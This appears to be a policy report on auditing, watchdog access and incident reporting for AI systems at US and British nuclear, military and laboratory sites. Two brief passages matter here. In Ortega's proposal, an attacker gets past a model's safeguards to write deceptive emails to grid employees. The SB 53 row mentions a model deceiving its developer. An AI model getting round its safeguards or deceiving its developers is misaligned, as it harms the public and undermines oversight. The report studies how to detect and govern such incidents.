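The U.S. Department of Energy's *Software Quality Assurance Criteria and Review Approach Document* (2025) is a checklist for auditing software at nuclear facilities and has been in effect since 18 November 2025. The inspectors who use it work in a separate office from the managers who oversee the sites. They check whether the contractor has an approved quality programme that covers software, whether staff apply it to particular programs, and whether the department's local officials supervise the contractor properly.

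The inspectors start with a list of the site's software, sorted by category, importance and owner. They choose some programs and pull their development, testing and change records, along with staff training files and three years of problem reports. They interview the people who own and use the software, quality managers, independent reviewers and cybersecurity staff. They also sit in on meetings where staff grade software or approve changes.

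Most of the questions begin with "how", and inspectors should follow any yes-or-no question with an open one. For the ventilation adviser in the plutonium building, they could ask:

- How did the contractor evaluate and select the supplier?
- How did staff establish that the software performs as specified?
- How did people outside the design team verify the design?
- How did staff find the causes of past problems and prevent a repeat?

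Auditors can learn more by asking several people the same question. The owner of an advisory AI system might say that operators treat its recommendations as optional, while a night-shift operator might admit to accepting them whenever the control room is busy.

The checklist has weaknesses when applied to AI. Inspectors choose from the contractor's list, which under Order 414.1F may leave out tools such as the planners' chatbot. The questions depend on somebody having specified what the software should do, which is hard for a learned model. The criteria do not cover training data or how far operators rely on the advice.

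### Three lines of assurance in British defence

British defence arranges its checks in three layers. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (1 September 2026) sets out two versions of this arrangement, one for activities such as firing exercises and one for the ministry's system for managing safety.

| Line | Who checks an activity | Who checks the safety system |
|---|---|---|
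| First | The unit carrying it out | Each of the four main parts of the ministry, through its chain of command |
| Second | The headquarters or safety centre above it, or in the armed forces the military command | The Directorate of Defence Safety and Support |
| Third | The Defence Safety Authority | The Government Internal Audit Agency |

If an army unit tested the target-recognition model on a firing range, its own staff would check that the approved version was installed. Army headquarters could compare several units and notice that one had stopped testing the gun's cut-off switch. The Defence Safety Authority could then examine the exercise independently. None of these checks would show whether the ministry's rules cover what units should do when a supplier updates a model. The second set of lines is responsible for checking that.

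The Defence Safety Authority writes the safety regulations and manages waivers from them, so a unit that wants an exception for an exercise has to ask an organisation that does not run it. The authority is less independent of the ministry's leadership than of the units. It reports to the defence secretary through the permanent secretary, the ministry's top civil servant, who is also responsible for the department's safety risk and chairs its safety committee. Civil regulators outside the ministry provide a further check.

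Three layers of review can also create false confidence if they all rely on the same evidence. If the unit, its headquarters and the authority each read the supplier's test report and nobody reruns a test, the second and third reviews add little.

### An audit of one AI system

A model audit of the ventilation adviser, a year after it entered service, could combine SUBSAFE's requirement for evidence with the Energy Department's questions. NASA's software handbook recommends setting audit criteria before a project starts, so the team knows what auditors will look for. This is especially important for AI because nobody can recreate records that the system did not log at the time.

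| Item | What auditors would examine | Accepted standard of evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved use | The safety analysis, compared with what operators actually use the adviser for | Yes, the approved documents |
| Model version | The model, its standing instructions, document library and connected tools, compared with the approved record | Yes if the contractor holds a fixed copy, no if the supplier runs the model |
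| Test evidence | Test cases, pass marks set in advance and results for this version | Yes for keeping test records, no for how much testing a learned model needs |
| Logs | The time, version, gauge readings, advice and operator's response for each recommendation | Yes for completeness, no for explaining why the model gave the advice |
| Overrides | How often operators rejected advice, and whether they were right | No |
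| Staff training | Qualification records, and a practical test with some bad advice | Yes for the records, no for skill at spotting bad advice |
| Open defects | Each known fault, its owner, its deadline and any temporary safeguard | Yes for tracking, no for proving that retraining has removed a fault |

Auditors can check that a model is the approved version by running its file through a standard calculation that produces a short code, called a hash, and comparing that hash with the one in the approval. If even one number in the model has changed, the hashes will differ. Any competent auditor will get the same result without having to trust the supplier.

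The auditors should rerun a sample of the test cases themselves, which could expose false records like those from the Tacoma foundry. An adviser built on a language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the original test team has to record the model's settings and the range of acceptable answers. Otherwise, the auditors cannot tell an altered result from normal variation.

Overrides are harder to judge because a low rejection rate proves little on its own, as with the army's gunners. If operators rejected 12 of 4,000 recommendations, the auditors could give an engineer a random sample of 200 accepted ones, with the gauge readings from the time. If the engineer would have rejected 10 of them, operators probably accepted about 200 bad recommendations over the year. No recognised standard sets a tolerable number, so the contractor and the department should agree on a limit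 before the adviser enters service.

The open defects need a combined review like the navy's. A slow gauge, a dim warning light and a fault that delays the adviser's recommendations might each be acceptable for a month, but together they could leave an operator without a timely warning.

The auditors should also examine the contractor's organisation, as in a functional audit. They could compare the official software list with purchase records and network traffic to find undeclared AI tools.

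Where no accepted standard exists, the auditors should say so in their report and not record a pass. The certificate would then cover only what they could verify, and the safety analysis would have to assume the worst about the rest. Somebody also needs the authority to disconnect the AI adviser if evidence is missing. Otherwise it could stay in use despite the gaps, much as the submarine USS Thresher went to sea after an inspection found substandard pipe joints and left most of the others untested.

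### Narrow certification and broad principles

AI principles cover far more than SUBSAFE does. The Pentagon calls for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and NSPM-11 adds robust, steerable and controllable. Two careful auditors could disagree about whether a system is "responsible" without either making a mistake, but they are much less likely to disagree about whether a valve passed its pressure test.

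A department can turn a principle into a requirement that auditors can test. For example, it might define "governable" to mean that an operator can disconnect the AI adviser from the control panel within five seconds. Auditors can time the disconnection, but somebody still has to argue that five seconds is fast enough and that disconnecting the adviser leaves the building safe.

A SUBSAFE-style programme for AI at hazardous sites could have a single purpose, to ensure that no AI failure can cause a release and that staff can run the building safely without AI. Its boundary would include the adviser, the independent pressure switch and its sensor, and every account that can change their settings. The evidence would come from switch tests, disconnection drills and access records.

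When the navy introduced computerised steering, known as fly-by-wire, on its Seawolf and Virginia submarines, it created a separate certification programme for the steering software and electronics, with its own requirements manual. According to NAVSEA, the programme covers the original design and all later changes, and it aims to ensure that the steering system neither causes an accident nor prevents recovery from one. This is a useful precedent for AI, although conventional steering software follows rules that engineers wrote and can inspect.

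A narrow programme would miss many harms that broad principles address, including biased personnel screening and unlawful surveillance. SUBSAFE can exclude fire and reactor accidents because other navy programmes cover them, but many AI harms do not yet have their own programme. A department that certified the adviser's physical safeguards could not honestly call the adviser "responsible" on the basis of that certificate.

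Hazardous sites should start with the narrow programme, because auditors can verify it now and its failures could kill people. The method is less useful for an AI system that summarises intelligence, because no engineer can define the limits of the harm it may do. Auditors can still check the model version, the logs and the source behind each statement, but whether the summary misled its readers is a matter of judgement.

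## Outside watchdogs and their access to secret sites

Most auditors of hazardous government sites work for the department they audit, so they are less likely to challenge a mistake by their own leaders. An outside watchdog is better placed to do so, provided it has experts with security clearances and a legal right to examine the site. Those experts also need access to people and records, and the department must be required to answer them.

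GAO and two other kinds of American watchdog meet these conditions to different degrees. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) advises the energy secretary on safety at nuclear weapons sites. Inspectors general audit and investigate the department they work in, but report to both its head and Congress.

| | Nuclear safety board | GAO | Pentagon inspector general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standing | Independent agency in the executive branch | Part of Congress | Independent office inside the Pentagon |
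| Cleared experts | Nuclear safety engineers, some of them resident at the sites | Auditors who cover the whole government | Auditors and investigators who cover one department |
| Access | Whatever the board considers necessary for its work | Most agency records, with weaker rights over foreign intelligence | Most Pentagon records, though the secretary can block some audits |
| Duty to answer | The energy secretary must publicly accept or reject a recommendation | The agency must tell Congress within 180 days what it has done | Managers state whether they agree, and the inspector general tracks what they do |

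### The nuclear safety board

*The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the US government shielded its weapons plants from independent oversight during the Cold War to maximise production, and that workers, nearby communities and the environment suffered serious harm. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988, after revelations of reckless operations at the plants. The board oversees about 100 facilities at 10 sites, including the Pantex plant in Texas, where staff assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. It reviews safety standards and building designs and investigates practices that could harm the public or workers, but it cannot fine a contractor or close a building.

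The ventilation adviser in the plutonium building would fall within the board's remit. The board's engineers could ask for the test results, question the operators and check whether the pressure switch works independently. If they thought the adviser was dangerous, they could urge the energy secretary to disconnect it, but they could not do so themselves.

The board's strongest tool is a formal recommendation. Before making one, the board must assess the risk and consider whether the proposed measures are technically and economically feasible. The secretary may accept or reject the recommendation, but must respond. If the secretary accepts it, the department writes an implementation plan with dates, and the board tracks the results.

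In 2020 the board issued a recommendation on the nuclear safety rules themselves, which it considered too weak to ensure consistent protection. The department's main planned response was a new order on how contractors write and maintain safety analyses. Experts from the department, industry and the board helped to draft the order, which was due on 27 December 2024. In May 2025 the department told the board that it could not give a new date, according to the board's January 2026 report to Congress (DNFSB, 2026). The order was still outstanding in July 2026, more than 18 months late. Clearer rules would have been useful as contractors started to add AI to their buildings and use it to draft safety analyses.

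### One member out of five

The board is meant to have five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. It needs three for a quorum, which it lost in January 2025. Patricia Lee has been the only member since the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left in October 2025. In November 2026 the Arms Control Association reported that the White House had still not nominated enough members.

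The board cannot issue formal recommendations without a quorum, as nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a campaigners' post, points out. But the board had delegated some of its functions to its staff and some of the chair's powers to others, so its engineers can still review facilities. Lee can still require reports from the energy secretary and report to Congress.

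The board is also still investigating safety concerns. In October 2025 it sent the department the results of an investigation at Pantex, prompted by workers' allegations about quality checks on parts that keep nuclear explosives safe during assembly. The board identified 19 ways to improve safety and asked for a response by 15 April 2026, but the department missed the deadline without explanation.

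Some career officials told the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) that the Department of Energy had not answered certain requests because the board lacked a quorum. In an April letter to the energy secretary, the board replied that the legal duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum (DNFSB, 2026). If the officials were right, a president could end outside oversight of the weapons plants by leaving board seats empty.

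### The 2026 dispute over access

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the energy secretary must give the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information the board considers necessary. The secretary may deny access to a person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the access for their duties. If the secretary denies a written request, the secretary must notify the board in writing, and the board must include the denial in its twice-yearly report to Congress.

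These reports show that relations worsened quickly. In July 2025 the DNFSB (2025) reported no denials. In January 2026 it again reported no formal denials, but complained of five delays and missed deadlines. In July 2026 the DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit denials and 17 overdue items that it regarded as denials in practice, although a few of the overdue items were already moot. It called the problems the most significant in its history.

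Most of the denials came from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons sites. Several concerned subcritical experiments in Nevada, in which scientists use explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

| What the NNSA withheld | Reason it gave |
|---|---|
| Regular calls in which sites discuss safety problems | The calls are for the NNSA and its contractors only |
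| Weekly highlights from Y-12, a uranium plant in Tennessee | They contain material from before a decision |
| Meetings on upgrades to buildings and safety equipment | They come before decisions and mostly concern other kinds of facility |
| Expert reviews behind two permanent exemptions at Pantex | The reviews are for internal purposes |
| Schedules of subcritical experiments | They go beyond the board's mission |

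The Pantex exemptions matter most for AI because they free two facilities from the safety-analysis requirements of Part 830, which would otherwise apply to any AI that could affect a nuclear building there. The board knows that officials approved the exemptions but cannot check their reasoning without the expert reviews. If a site asked for a similar exemption for a building with an AI adviser, officials could withhold their reasons in the same way.

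Officials can also decide before the board has seen the evidence. For five months in 2025, the board's staff tried to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory for subcritical experiments. The NNSA's own expert analysis had found no technical justification for exempting the laboratory from some fire-safety requirements. While the staff waited, NNSA leaders conditionally approved the exemption.

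At Pantex, the board wanted to review the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives, because stray electricity from a tester could be extremely dangerous. The board's staff asked for 33 documents and met twice with people at Pantex and Sandia. On 11 March 2026 the NNSA suspended its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the board's powers, and the review was still on hold in July.

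### Who decides what the board may see

The suspension came a day after two senior officials sent new instructions to the department's field offices. They told staff not to act on any request that might exceed the board's authority, but to refer it to headquarters. The officials argued that the board is an adviser, not a regulator, and that the president and secretary have their own duties to protect these sites. They concluded that the board should receive safety standards now in force but not drafts, and nothing about buildings that are not defence nuclear facilities. The officials also noted that the safety of atomic weapons lies outside the board's functions.

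The department is right that the board cannot give orders and that parts of a weapons site are outside its remit, but the board has the better legal argument on access to drafts and weapons information. In 2020 Congress amended the law to bar the board from publishing protected deliberative information, a rule that would make little sense if the board had no right to receive that information. The exclusion for atomic weapons includes a sentence that gives the board any weapons information it needs for its other work, but the officials left that sentence out of their instructions.

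The department took much the same position in a 2018 order. Congress responded by narrowing the secretary's grounds for refusing access. GAO then found that the order had wrongly let the department decide what the board could see. The department revised the order and signed an agreement on access in February 2022. The 2026 instructions revived several of the old arguments and override any departmental order that conflicts with them.

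AI will make the limits of the board's remit harder to draw. A pressure switch in a plutonium building clearly belongs to a defence nuclear facility, but the maintenance planners' chatbot might run on servers in an ordinary office block and serve twenty other buildings. Under the March instructions, a cautious official could withhold the chatbot's records as non-nuclear. The Nevada office has already started blacking out passages about other kinds of facility in reports it sends to the board. The board objected that this could hide safety information.

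In its July report, the board also complained that it could not see many draft safety directives. Order 414.1F, with its narrower software rules, took effect less than four weeks later. If the order's draft was among those withheld, the board had no chance to point out that the new rules could miss tools such as the planners' chatbot.

The dispute has also reduced what the public can see. The board has stopped posting its resident inspectors' weekly reports and other technical documents while it and the department review how sensitive the documents are, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. Neugeboren (2026) reported on 23 November in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

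### The board's rules for its own AI

The DNFSB's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a directive on how the board's own staff may use AI, took effect in January and does not apply to the sites the board oversees. An internal council assesses each proposed use, and a senior manager approves or rejects it. Staff must check citations against the original source, and a qualified expert must review AI output before it informs the board's work. The system logs what staff enter and what the AI produces, and the board publishes a list of its approved uses.

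The board's staff may never enter classified information into an AI tool on its network. The rule protects secrets, but engineers must then read classified safety documents without AI help, while contractors may be using AI to write theirs faster. A board with a small staff could struggle to keep up.

### GAO and the Responsible AI programme

The Pentagon started its Responsible AI programme with five ethical principles in February 2020. In May 2021 the deputy defense secretary added six tenets on oversight, trust among troops, development and buying, requirements, cooperation and staff skills. The tenets are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told Eisner that they amount to "a memo", not a department instruction.

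The Responsible AI Division, which supports the programme, has two tasks that can conflict. According to GAO, it should build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, but also streamline policy and regulatory barriers. A six-week test, for example, could count as a way to build trust or as a barrier to streamline.

GAO published its review of the programme on 14 October 2026. It had surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon between June and August 2025: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies that handle military intelligence, maps and satellite images, and threats from weapons of mass destruction. Each answered questions about one AI use case. The main results appear in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026):

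- **Staff.** Officials thought it unlikely that the division, with only 3 of its 10 posts filled, would fill the others during its reorganisation.
- **The plan.** In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan for putting the tenets into practice were incomplete.
- **Coordination.** The council that brings the different parts of the department together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI.
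- **Requirements.** In four of the ten cases, officials said that no project requirements matched the tenets.
- **Classified networks.** The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available there.
- **Suppliers.** The Air Force reported that companies' proprietary models were not transparent about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

The results showed some progress. Every component had taken at least one step towards governing its chosen system, and nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies. Some projects were still at an early stage. Seven of the ten officials expected continuous monitoring after deployment.

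GAO warned that the survey cannot represent the whole department. Four of the ten use cases lacked matching requirements, but even if GAO had picked the ten at random, the share among the Pentagon's 378 reported use cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The survey also relied on officials' accounts of their own projects, and they may be reluctant to report failings.

The survey is better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are. The missing requirements are serious because they leave an auditor with nothing to test a system against. If a project never specified how often a target-recognition model may mistake a civilian car for a military one, no test result can count as a failure.

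The problems on classified networks and with suppliers are likely to grow, because the Pentagon plans to put the most capable commercial models on its secret networks. A project on those networks could be using a model whose training data it cannot examine, and lack the tools to assess that model. Better contracts would help, for example by giving the government rights to test the model and inspect data. But Pentagon officials told GAO in a separate review that they were not prepared to collect lessons from AI purchases because department policy did not require it.

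GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council, setting out its duties and how often it meets, and address the division's staffing needs. The council resumed its meetings in August 2025 but could lapse again without a charter. During the gap, officials from four components ran into problems that they thought meetings could have helped solve. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble learning how others governed AI while it built its own system.

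The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. It had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published them, and it did not tell Eisner when it would. There is some reason to doubt that it will act, since Hegseth had complained in January about staffing and committee cycles that take months or years, and GAO had recommended more staff and a better-run committee.

### Inspectors general

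An inspector general is harder to keep out because the office is already inside the department. Its auditors hold clearances, know how the department works and can demand documents. The intelligence agencies also have inspectors general, who matter more there because GAO cannot sue for records of activities the president designates as foreign intelligence.

Inspectors general have limited independence. The defense secretary can block an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general that involves operational plans or intelligence if national security requires it, but Congress must receive an explanation. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025, President Trump removed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

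The Pentagon's inspector general has examined how the department's AI office governs and buys AI. The inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* artificial intelligence processes listed two recommendations, one "closed" and one "resolved". The inspector general closes a recommendation only after verifying the change, but may call it resolved once managers have agreed to act.

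On 29 June 2026 the DoW Office of Inspector General announced a new project, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). The announcement does not state the project's scope, but it will probably cover the recommendations from the earlier evaluation. In a follow-up, inspectors can ask for proof that managers did what they agreed to do. Here they may first have to establish who is now responsible, because the AI office has moved, been reorganised and changed its name since then.

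### Whether secrecy rules out an outside audit

One objection to outside audits is that some sites are too secret for them. Each additional person who knows how a targeting model fails could leak the information. Officials may also write less frankly if outsiders can read their drafts.

The nuclear safety board's record is strong evidence against a general ban on outside access to secret sites. For most of three decades, its staff examined plants that handle some of the country's most closely guarded secrets, and by the board's account the department cooperated fully. An outside regulator can even stop dangerous work at a military site, as the CDC did when it suspended work at the army's Fort Detrick laboratory. Watchdogs can also publish part of what they find, although the law bars the safety board from publishing protected information. The Pentagon inspector general, for example, released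 a redacted version of the AI evaluation.

The same approach could work for AI. Cleared auditors could rerun tests of a target-recognition model on a classified network. They could publish how many tests they ran, whether the installed version matched the approved one, and how many known faults had no deadline for repair. The list of conditions in which the model fails would stay secret. The public would have to trust the auditors' judgement, but that is better than trusting the department alone.

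Frank discussion deserves some protection, and a watchdog does not need to see every email about a draft. But if the watchdog sees a safety exemption only after officials have approved it, as happened with the underground laboratory, its advice comes too late to influence the decision.

Commercial secrecy may be a bigger obstacle for outside auditors than military secrecy. A security clearance lets an auditor into a weapons plant, but it does not require an AI company to reveal its training data. The government can secure access to that data most easily before it signs the contract, when the supplier still wants the sale.

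### Whether advice changes anything

The three watchdogs mainly advise, and departments can ignore them. In 2019 the safety board recommended better protection at the Savannah River site in South Carolina, which handles tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads, but the department rejected it. The board then required yearly reports on safety improvements there, and the department missed the one due in April 2026. GAO recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed, but had sent no further information by September 2025.

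Other advice has worked. GAO recommended a regular process for checking whether the Pentagon's AI strategy needed an update, and the Pentagon issued one in March 2024. In June 2025 the safety board questioned whether controls at Hanford, a former plutonium site in Washington state, would prevent an explosion of radioactive waste after an earthquake. The Energy Department briefed the board that September and delivered its report some months late.

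These examples show that advice can sometimes get a department to do work it would otherwise have put off. They do not show that the advice made anyone safer, because writing a review process is easier than hiring specialists, and a report on safety controls does not repair them.

The 2018 access dispute is the strongest case for advisory watchdogs. The board could not overrule the department, but Congress could, and it changed the law. The board's advice worked because the board could document the problem and Congress was willing to act, though it took about four years to get from the department's order to the agreement on access.

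In 2026 the board has fewer ways to apply pressure. It cannot issue formal recommendations, it has suspended many of its public reports, and it depends on Congress to respond to its letters. Filling the empty seats would restore its main tool, the formal recommendation, without changing the law. Congress could go further for AI by requiring a hazardous site to disconnect an AI system if the department fails to answer a watchdog's safety question by a set date. The department could still reject the advice, but it could no longer keep the system running by not replying. The main drawback of a late answer about the ventilation adviser would be running the fans at a fixed speed for a while, since the building should be safe without the adviser.

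## Reporting incidents and near misses

Auditors and watchdogs visit a facility only occasionally, so most reports of faults have to come from the staff who run and maintain the equipment. A reporting scheme sets out which events they must report, how quickly and to whom. The main US schemes for nuclear sites, the armed forces and pathogen laboratories predate current AI and are mostly triggered by physical harm, so a dangerous mistake by an AI system can go unreported under all three.

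### The Energy Department's occurrence reports

The Energy Department calls a reportable event an "occurrence". Its Order 232.2A, from 2017, covers accelerators as well as nuclear facilities and sorts occurrences into ten groups, including injuries, contamination, breaches of nuclear safety limits and problems with nuclear explosives. The department has been rewriting its orders since 2025, so some details may have changed.

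An event can count as an occurrence even if it harms no one. For example, if the pressure difference in the plutonium building fell below 25 pascals and staff kept working, they would violate a technical safety requirement. The contractor would have to report the violation even if no plutonium escaped.

Staff first tell the facility manager, who must decide how serious the occurrence is within two hours of its discovery. The most serious occurrences require a prompt call to the department. A written notification normally follows by the end of the next working day, and a final report on causes and corrective actions within 45 days. The reports go into a central database that other sites can search, so engineers in South Carolina can learn from a fan failure in New Mexico before one of their own fans fails.

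The tenth group covers management concerns, including near misses. An event counts as a near miss if no more than one barrier kept it from having reportable consequences. The barrier can be a locked door, an alarm or an attentive technician.

### Mishap classes in the armed forces

The Pentagon classifies a mishap by its worst injury or its total cost, whichever gives the higher class. The thresholds for these classes took effect in October 2019.

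| Class | Injury or illness | Cost of damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Death or permanent total disability | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft |
| B | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $600,000 to $2.5 million |
| C | At least one day away from work | $60,000 to $600,000 |
| D | Lesser injuries that still require a record | $25,000 to $60,000 |

The mishap classes do not match the severity levels that engineers use before a system enters service. An accident that caused $8 million of damage and hurt nobody would be a class A mishap, but under the 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E it would only be "critical", the second-highest level.

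A unit immediately reports a class A mishap up its chain of command and informs its service's safety centre. A safety investigation follows. Units have more time to report less serious mishaps, and the inquiry is smaller. Damage caused directly by an enemy does not count as a mishap.

Grading incidents by harm and cost makes it easy to compare years and decide how much effort to put into an investigation. But an incident's class is a poor guide to how dangerous its cause was. If a faulty targeting model pointed a gun at a friendly vehicle and the gunner refused to fire, there would be no harm or cost, so the event would have no class. The services also collect near-miss reports, each through its own system, but those records depend much more on whether someone makes the effort to write one.

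### Releases and exposures in pathogen laboratories

A laboratory that holds select agents (listed pathogens and toxins) must notify the CDC or the Department of Agriculture immediately if it discovers a theft, a loss, or a release that exposes a worker or gets past the primary barrier, such as a safety cabinet. It then has seven days to submit a full written report. Staff can usually clean up a tube that breaks inside a working cabinet without telling the government, but they must report one that breaks on the floor, even if nobody falls ill.

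The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has separate reporting rules for research with engineered genetic material. Laboratories must immediately report a spill that clearly exposes someone, and high-containment laboratories must also immediately report one that may have exposed someone. Laboratories have 30 days to report other significant problems. One accident with an engineered select agent may therefore require reports to two agencies. The CDC can respond by inspecting the laboratory or suspending its work.

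### One wrong instruction in three buildings

Suppose the plutonium building, an army workshop that machines explosives and a laboratory that studies anthrax all use the same AI maintenance adviser. At each site, a technician is about to change an exhaust filter. The adviser tells the technician to open the filter housing before closing the damper that isolates it from contaminated air. The technician checks the approved procedure, notices the mistake and stops before opening anything, so nobody is hurt.

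| | Plutonium building | Explosives workshop | Anthrax laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of the mistake the technician caught | Required if the technician was the only barrier | No mishap report, but possibly a near-miss report to the army | No federal report |
| Report if the technician had opened the housing and material had escaped | Required | Required if the injury or cost reaches a threshold | Required immediately |
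| Where the report would mention AI | In the description, if the writer thinks of it | In the description, if the writer thinks of it | In the description, if the writer thinks of it |

The Energy Department's scheme is the most likely to record the mistake, but a manager could argue that a sentence on a screen is not an event. If a lock also kept the housing shut while the damper was open, it would count as a second barrier, and there would be no duty to report. The contractor might still have to report a possible inadequacy in the safety analysis if it assumed that the adviser could not give such an instruction.

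AI's role could go unrecorded even after an accident. The Energy Department's cause codes cover design, equipment, human performance, management, communication and training, but have no entry for AI. If the technician had followed the bad instruction, an analyst could reasonably have chosen "human performance" because the technician would have departed from the approved procedure. Someone who later searched the database for AI failures would probably not find the case.

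A simple improvement would be to add a compulsory question to all three forms on whether an AI system advised on the work or carried it out, and if so, which version. This would miss some cases, because a technician might receive the instruction on a printed work order and never learn that an AI wrote it. Maintenance software should therefore mark AI-written instructions, so that the person filling in the form can answer.

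### Why near misses matter

Suppose the adviser gives 20 dangerous instructions a year at one site, and technicians catch 99% of them. The site would have about one accident and 99 near misses every five years. Each near miss could reveal the same fault as the accident. If the site reports only accidents, managers may spend four years believing that the adviser works well.

Near-miss reports also make it easier to interpret a low rejection rate like that of the army's gunners. They help to show whether operators are careless or the AI rarely errs, but they must be combined with checks on a sample of accepted advice because they omit mistakes that nobody noticed.

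Near-miss reports may increase because the adviser is getting worse or because a new manager has persuaded staff to speak up. If a department judged sites by their number of reports, the sites would quickly learn to report less.

People have good reasons not to report incidents. A technician who reports bad advice from an AI system loses half an hour to paperwork, may embarrass the manager who bought the system, and may have to admit to having followed similar advice the week before. To encourage reporting, American civil aviation has since 1976 let pilots and others send reports to NASA instead of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally does not punish an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

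Energy Department contractors may not retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns, and federal law protects service members who report dangers to an inspector general or to Congress. These rules help people who have already suffered retaliation and can prove it, which may take years. The aviation scheme is meant to prevent retaliation by removing reporters' names and most of their fear of punishment.

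### A proposal modelled on civil regimes

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a compulsory incident scheme for companies that offer the most capable AI models to the public. Ortega groups advanced AI with nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research because the worst accident or attack in each could kill thousands of people within months. Ortega uses the incident schemes in the three older fields as templates because the government already runs them.

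| Phase | What happens | Civil model |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The company writes a "national security case" before release, and must report any event that weakens a claim in it | Lists of reportable events at the NRC, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and NIH |
| Rapid response | The company notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovery, and the agency coordinates containment if necessary | Notification deadlines at the NRC, the NTSB and NIH |
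| Hardening defences | The agency investigates the cause and can order all relevant companies to improve their safeguards | NRC investigations and rules, inspections of select-agent laboratories, and NTSB investigations followed by FAA rules |

The national security case is a safety case about extreme threats, such as a model that helps someone attack a power grid. In Ortega's example, a company has argued that nobody can get past its model's safeguards, but then discovers that an attacker has used the model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. Because this weakens its argument, the company calls the agency six hours later, and the agency warns the grid. About three weeks after the call, the agency starts to investigate, studies the attacker's exchanges with the model and finds a new way around the safeguards. Other companies then have to test their own models against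 it.

The civil schemes support Ortega's case for including near misses. In 2024 a nuclear plant in Connecticut reported that a secondary containment, which helps to hold back radiation after a meltdown, had not worked for eight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required the report even though there was no sign of a meltdown.

Ortega's scheme matches the NRC's less closely on what counts as an incident. The NRC gives every operator the same list of physical events, such as the start of an emergency cooling system. Under Ortega's scheme, the list depends on what each company has claimed about its own model, so a company could reduce its reporting by claiming less. Ortega recognises this and suggests that the agency review each case and insist on broad claims, for instance that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But broad claims bring back the vagueness that Ortega wants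 to avoid, and Ortega does not specify how much evidence it takes to weaken one.

A 24-hour deadline fits the civil models better, though those models vary more than the proposal suggests. The NRC's deadlines range from one to 24 hours, depending on severity. Ortega cites a 24-hour limit at NIH, whose rules also require some reports immediately and others within 30 days. The final phase lets one agency both investigate and issue orders. This resembles the NRC, but in aviation the NTSB investigates and the FAA makes the rules, so investigators can criticise the rule-maker.

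The main difficulty for weapons laboratories and military bases is deciding who reports an incident. Ortega assigns the duty to the company, which can watch how customers use its public service. If the Pentagon installs the same model on a classified network, the company may see nothing. The government would then both discover the fault and receive the report. Ortega limits the proposal to public releases and does not specify which agency would receive reports or how the scheme would treat models that anyone can download.

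The filter mistake would not qualify either, because a national security case does not cover dampers. But the principle could work for the plutonium building if the contractor had to report any event that weakened a claim about AI in the approved safety analysis. The existing duty to report a possible inadequacy in that analysis is already close to such a requirement.

### Gaps in AI incident governance

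Civil AI rules do not yet provide a complete model to copy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compared laws, public databases and proposed reporting forms, and found inconsistent definitions and no standard requirements for monitoring and reporting.

| Scheme | Does an event without harm count? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Generally no | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
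| California's SB 53, critical safety incidents | In one case, when a model deceives its developer in a way that greatly raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| AI Incident Database, a public collection | Yes, if harm nearly occurred | None |

New York has adopted California's definition. The filter mistake would fall outside both the European and Californian definitions. The EU also exempts military uses. The public database could accept a report of the mistake, but staff at a secret site could not submit one.

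Counting incidents is also harder for AI than for pumps. If the adviser gives the same wrong instruction at 40 bases, the database could record one incident, for the single fault in the model, or 40, for the bases where it endangered people. A useful record would include both numbers, but Sidhu and colleagues found no agreed way to decide where an incident begins and ends.

They found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses, although other dangerous industries routinely look for them. Automatic detection is not enough. In one analysis they cite, of cloud services that run generative AI, 38.3% of incident reports came from people rather than automated monitors. Those services are commercial, and their customers complain quickly. In an explosives workshop with a dozen technicians, a fault could go unreported for much longer.

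An investigator also needs to know what the user requested, what permissions the system had at the time, what it did and what had recently changed. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI agents' memory systems may not preserve enough of this information, especially when several agents work together. Even a report filed within an hour has limited value if the system has already overwritten its log.

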